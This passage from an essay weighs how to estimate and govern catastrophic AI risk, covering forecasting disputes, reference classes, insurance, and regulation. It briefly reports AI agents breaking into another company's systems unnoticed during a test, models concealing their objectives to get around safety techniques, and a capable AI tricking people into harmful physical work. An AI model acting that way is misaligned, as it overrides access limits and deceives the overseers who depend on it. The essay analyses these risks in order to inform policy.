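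Most of the expected harm from AI can also come from the worst outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changed. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the second figure. A 10% chance of exactly a million deaths means 100,000 expected deaths, whereas a 1% chance of extinction means 83 million. Taleb's objection to Tetlock applies here, because the probability of passing a threshold doesn't measure how far past it the harm could go.

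Limiting exposure is also possible with AI, and it does not require agreement on the probability of disaster. A company can restrict what an AI system may do, keep it away from power grids and weapons, and retain a way to shut it down. This works only as long as the limits hold, and a system capable enough to be dangerous may, unlike a flood, look for weaknesses in them and get around them.

Extreme value theory is of little use here. A river produces floods of every height, so small floods give some information about large ones. A permanent loss of control over AI differs in kind from a chatbot's mistake, so no sample of such mistakes can show how often it would occur. The process that generates the risk also changes within months. The answers in the latest AI Impacts survey were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Anthropic now warns investors that its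 models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events, but argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

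An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superhuman AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can deduce a probability from a reliable model. Scientists do this for asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with physical calculations of how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technical progress and government decisions, for which no comparable theory exists. The philosopher Herman Cappelen and his colleagues list four ways humanity could survive: scientists fail to build extremely powerful AI, governments stop them, the AI has harmless goals, or people can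 reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is about 66%. Critics say the list may be incomplete. For example, several powerful AI systems might keep each other in check, in which case the calculation would overstate the risk.

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the same kind of speculation other people engage in.

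A good track record may be little reason to trust a forecaster's judgement of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, exposing this flaw would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score, which is still hundreds of times more than the tournaments have asked.

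Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the rules reward reporting the average, 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. But the average is the right figure for calculating expected harm, which weakens this last point.

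### The replies

Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make claims about the future, only more vaguely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement of probability. She adds that forecasts are useful because they change with the evidence. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. This shows that a crowd can track a developing crisis, but these forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border and had many past invasions to compare it with.

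A reader of the essay objected that estimates of the risk could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and set aside the possibility that the estimates are too low. Placing the burden there is a defensible principle for a liberal state, but it is a political choice and doesn't show that the risk is small.

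The two sides differ less over cheap measures than over drastic ones. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.1%. A halt that costs $2 trillion and cuts the chance by nine tenths is worthwhile only if it is above 22%. Anyone who accepts either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the surveyed researchers' 10% should therefore support the safety measure and oppose the halt. But if the disaster is extinction, and is valued as a hundred times worse, the halt is worthwhile above 0.22%, which both estimates exceed. As in the dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus, the value placed on the worst outcome can matter more than its probability.

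### How much the reference class decides

The economist Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find out what reference classes imply for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. He wanted starting points that people could then adjust, and called the exercise rough. These are his figures for extinction over 50 years:

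| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Incidents with current AI systems | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

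The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Choices within a class matter almost as much. The 67% is the share of large-animal genera that died out after humans arrived. If humans are counted as one of four genera of great apes, and the other three caused no extinctions, the average falls to 17%. If they are counted as one of 72 genera of primates, it falls to 0.9%.

The figures for inventions depend on how many someone counts. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff combines that record with a standard prior. After n inventions without extinction, the next one has a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing it, which is 6.3% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 80. A prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely gives 1/(n + 2) instead, or 11% after seven, because with so few cases the result comes mostly from the prior.

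Freitas-Groff's starting probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on choices such as the method of averaging. An ordinary weighted average over all the classes gives about 4%, while a geometric average, which gives small values more influence, gives 0.03%. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control range from 5% to 60%.

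Critics call this kind of argument reference-class tennis, because each side can answer the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. It does show that someone who thinks of AI as a new species should worry far more than someone who thinks of it as another alleged threat. Narayanan and Kapoor can also cite the table, because a range spanning a factor of more than 1,000 gives a government little guidance.

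### What the incidents of 2026 can show

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that the researchers running the test had not known about the break-in, that hundreds of agents had coordinated, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the number of agents at 700.

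These incidents show that AI agents can enter outside systems without anyone intending it, and that a developer can fail to notice. But 700 agents built on the same model probably share the same flaws, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. Nobody can calculate a general rate from the disclosures either, because companies report only the cases they find, and outsiders don't know how many tests went as planned.

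The incidents provide even less information about catastrophes, because they killed nobody and so left no death tolls from which to estimate a tail. Breaking into a computer network also does not test whether an AI system could produce a deadly virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, the computer scientist Eric Xing argues that producing one requires many delicate physical steps, any of which can fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much more capable system could trick a person into carrying them out.

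How far people should change their minds after an event depends on how likely they thought it was. Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. The first had given a 1% chance to a very disruptive cyberattack that used AI, and the second had given it 80%. By Bayes' theorem, learning that an event has happened can multiply a person's estimate by at most one divided by the probability they had given the event. If the attack happens, the first person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe can rise to at most 1 in 10,000, and the second's to at most 12.5%. Both may have learned something, but at those limits their estimates would still differ by a factor of about a thousand.

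Unlike historians of nuclear near misses, AI developers can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times and count the failures. The count is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. According to Nolan, Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

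### How insurers are responding

Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, and its filing included 93 pages on risks. It warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Insurers currently offer little cover. The reinsurer Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, while specialist insurers estimate that the largest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

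Shared models are a large part of why AI failures are hard to insure. Suppose 1,000 firms each buy a $10 million policy against AI failures, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays $100 million in an average year and has less than a 0.1% chance of paying more than $210 million. If the firms all use the same model and always fail together, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Martin Eling, an insurance economist, reaches a similar conclusion in a study described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He thinks insurers can cover errors with clear causes and limited losses, but will find it much harder to cover failures that hit many organisations together or extreme scenarios with little history.

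Many insurers already bear AI risks that they never priced. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects similar exclusions to spread to other policies, such as directors' liability cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a backward step and said it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

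Exclusions and low coverage limits cap what insurers can lose, but the remaining losses fall on the AI company until its money runs out, and then on the victims or the state. Some industry officials therefore want the US government to cover the largest liabilities. That would compensate victims, but unless the government charged for the coverage or set conditions, developers would have less reason to be careful.

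### Rules that need no agreed probability

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, their rules may prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may act too late.

Legislators have mostly avoided estimating how likely a disaster is. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A 2025 California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks. Neither threshold depends on a forecast, but developers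 and officials still have to judge how much protection is enough.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. TVW reports that President Trump signed orders to limit state regulation, and that developers let intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release, though no law requires them to. A voluntary scheme can start quickly, but a developer can leave it when safety measures put it at a competitive disadvantage.

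In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies urge the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They give no probability of disaster. Their request resembles Sunstein's advice to pay for the ability to prevent an irreversible harm later, and it would cost far less than stopping now.

### Precaution against building AI and against doing without it

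The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of people developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent research and precautionary measures. It does not specify which measures. Scher's institute goes further and expects superhuman AI built with current methods to go catastrophically wrong, which would justify not building it at all.

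Many people could also die if we do without AI. Anthropic tells investors that the technology could bring leaps in curing disease, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company has an obvious interest in making that claim, but the claim may be right. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that even a lack of insurance could delay useful applications. A precautionary principle that forbids any serious risk would forbid both building AI and abandoning it, as it forbade both spraying and waiting in the fungus example.

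About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, so by this rough calculation the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should accept the delay if it would remove even a hundredth of the risk, while someone who puts it at 0.38% should accept it only if it would remove about a fifth. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

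A delay in one country may remove none of the danger if developers elsewhere carry on, and could increase it if they are less careful. An international halt would avoid this, but governments would need extensive powers to enforce it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. A halt that lapses unless governments renew it, like the emergency powers Ackerman proposed, would reduce the risk of centralized control, but developers would need to make enough progress on safety before it ended.
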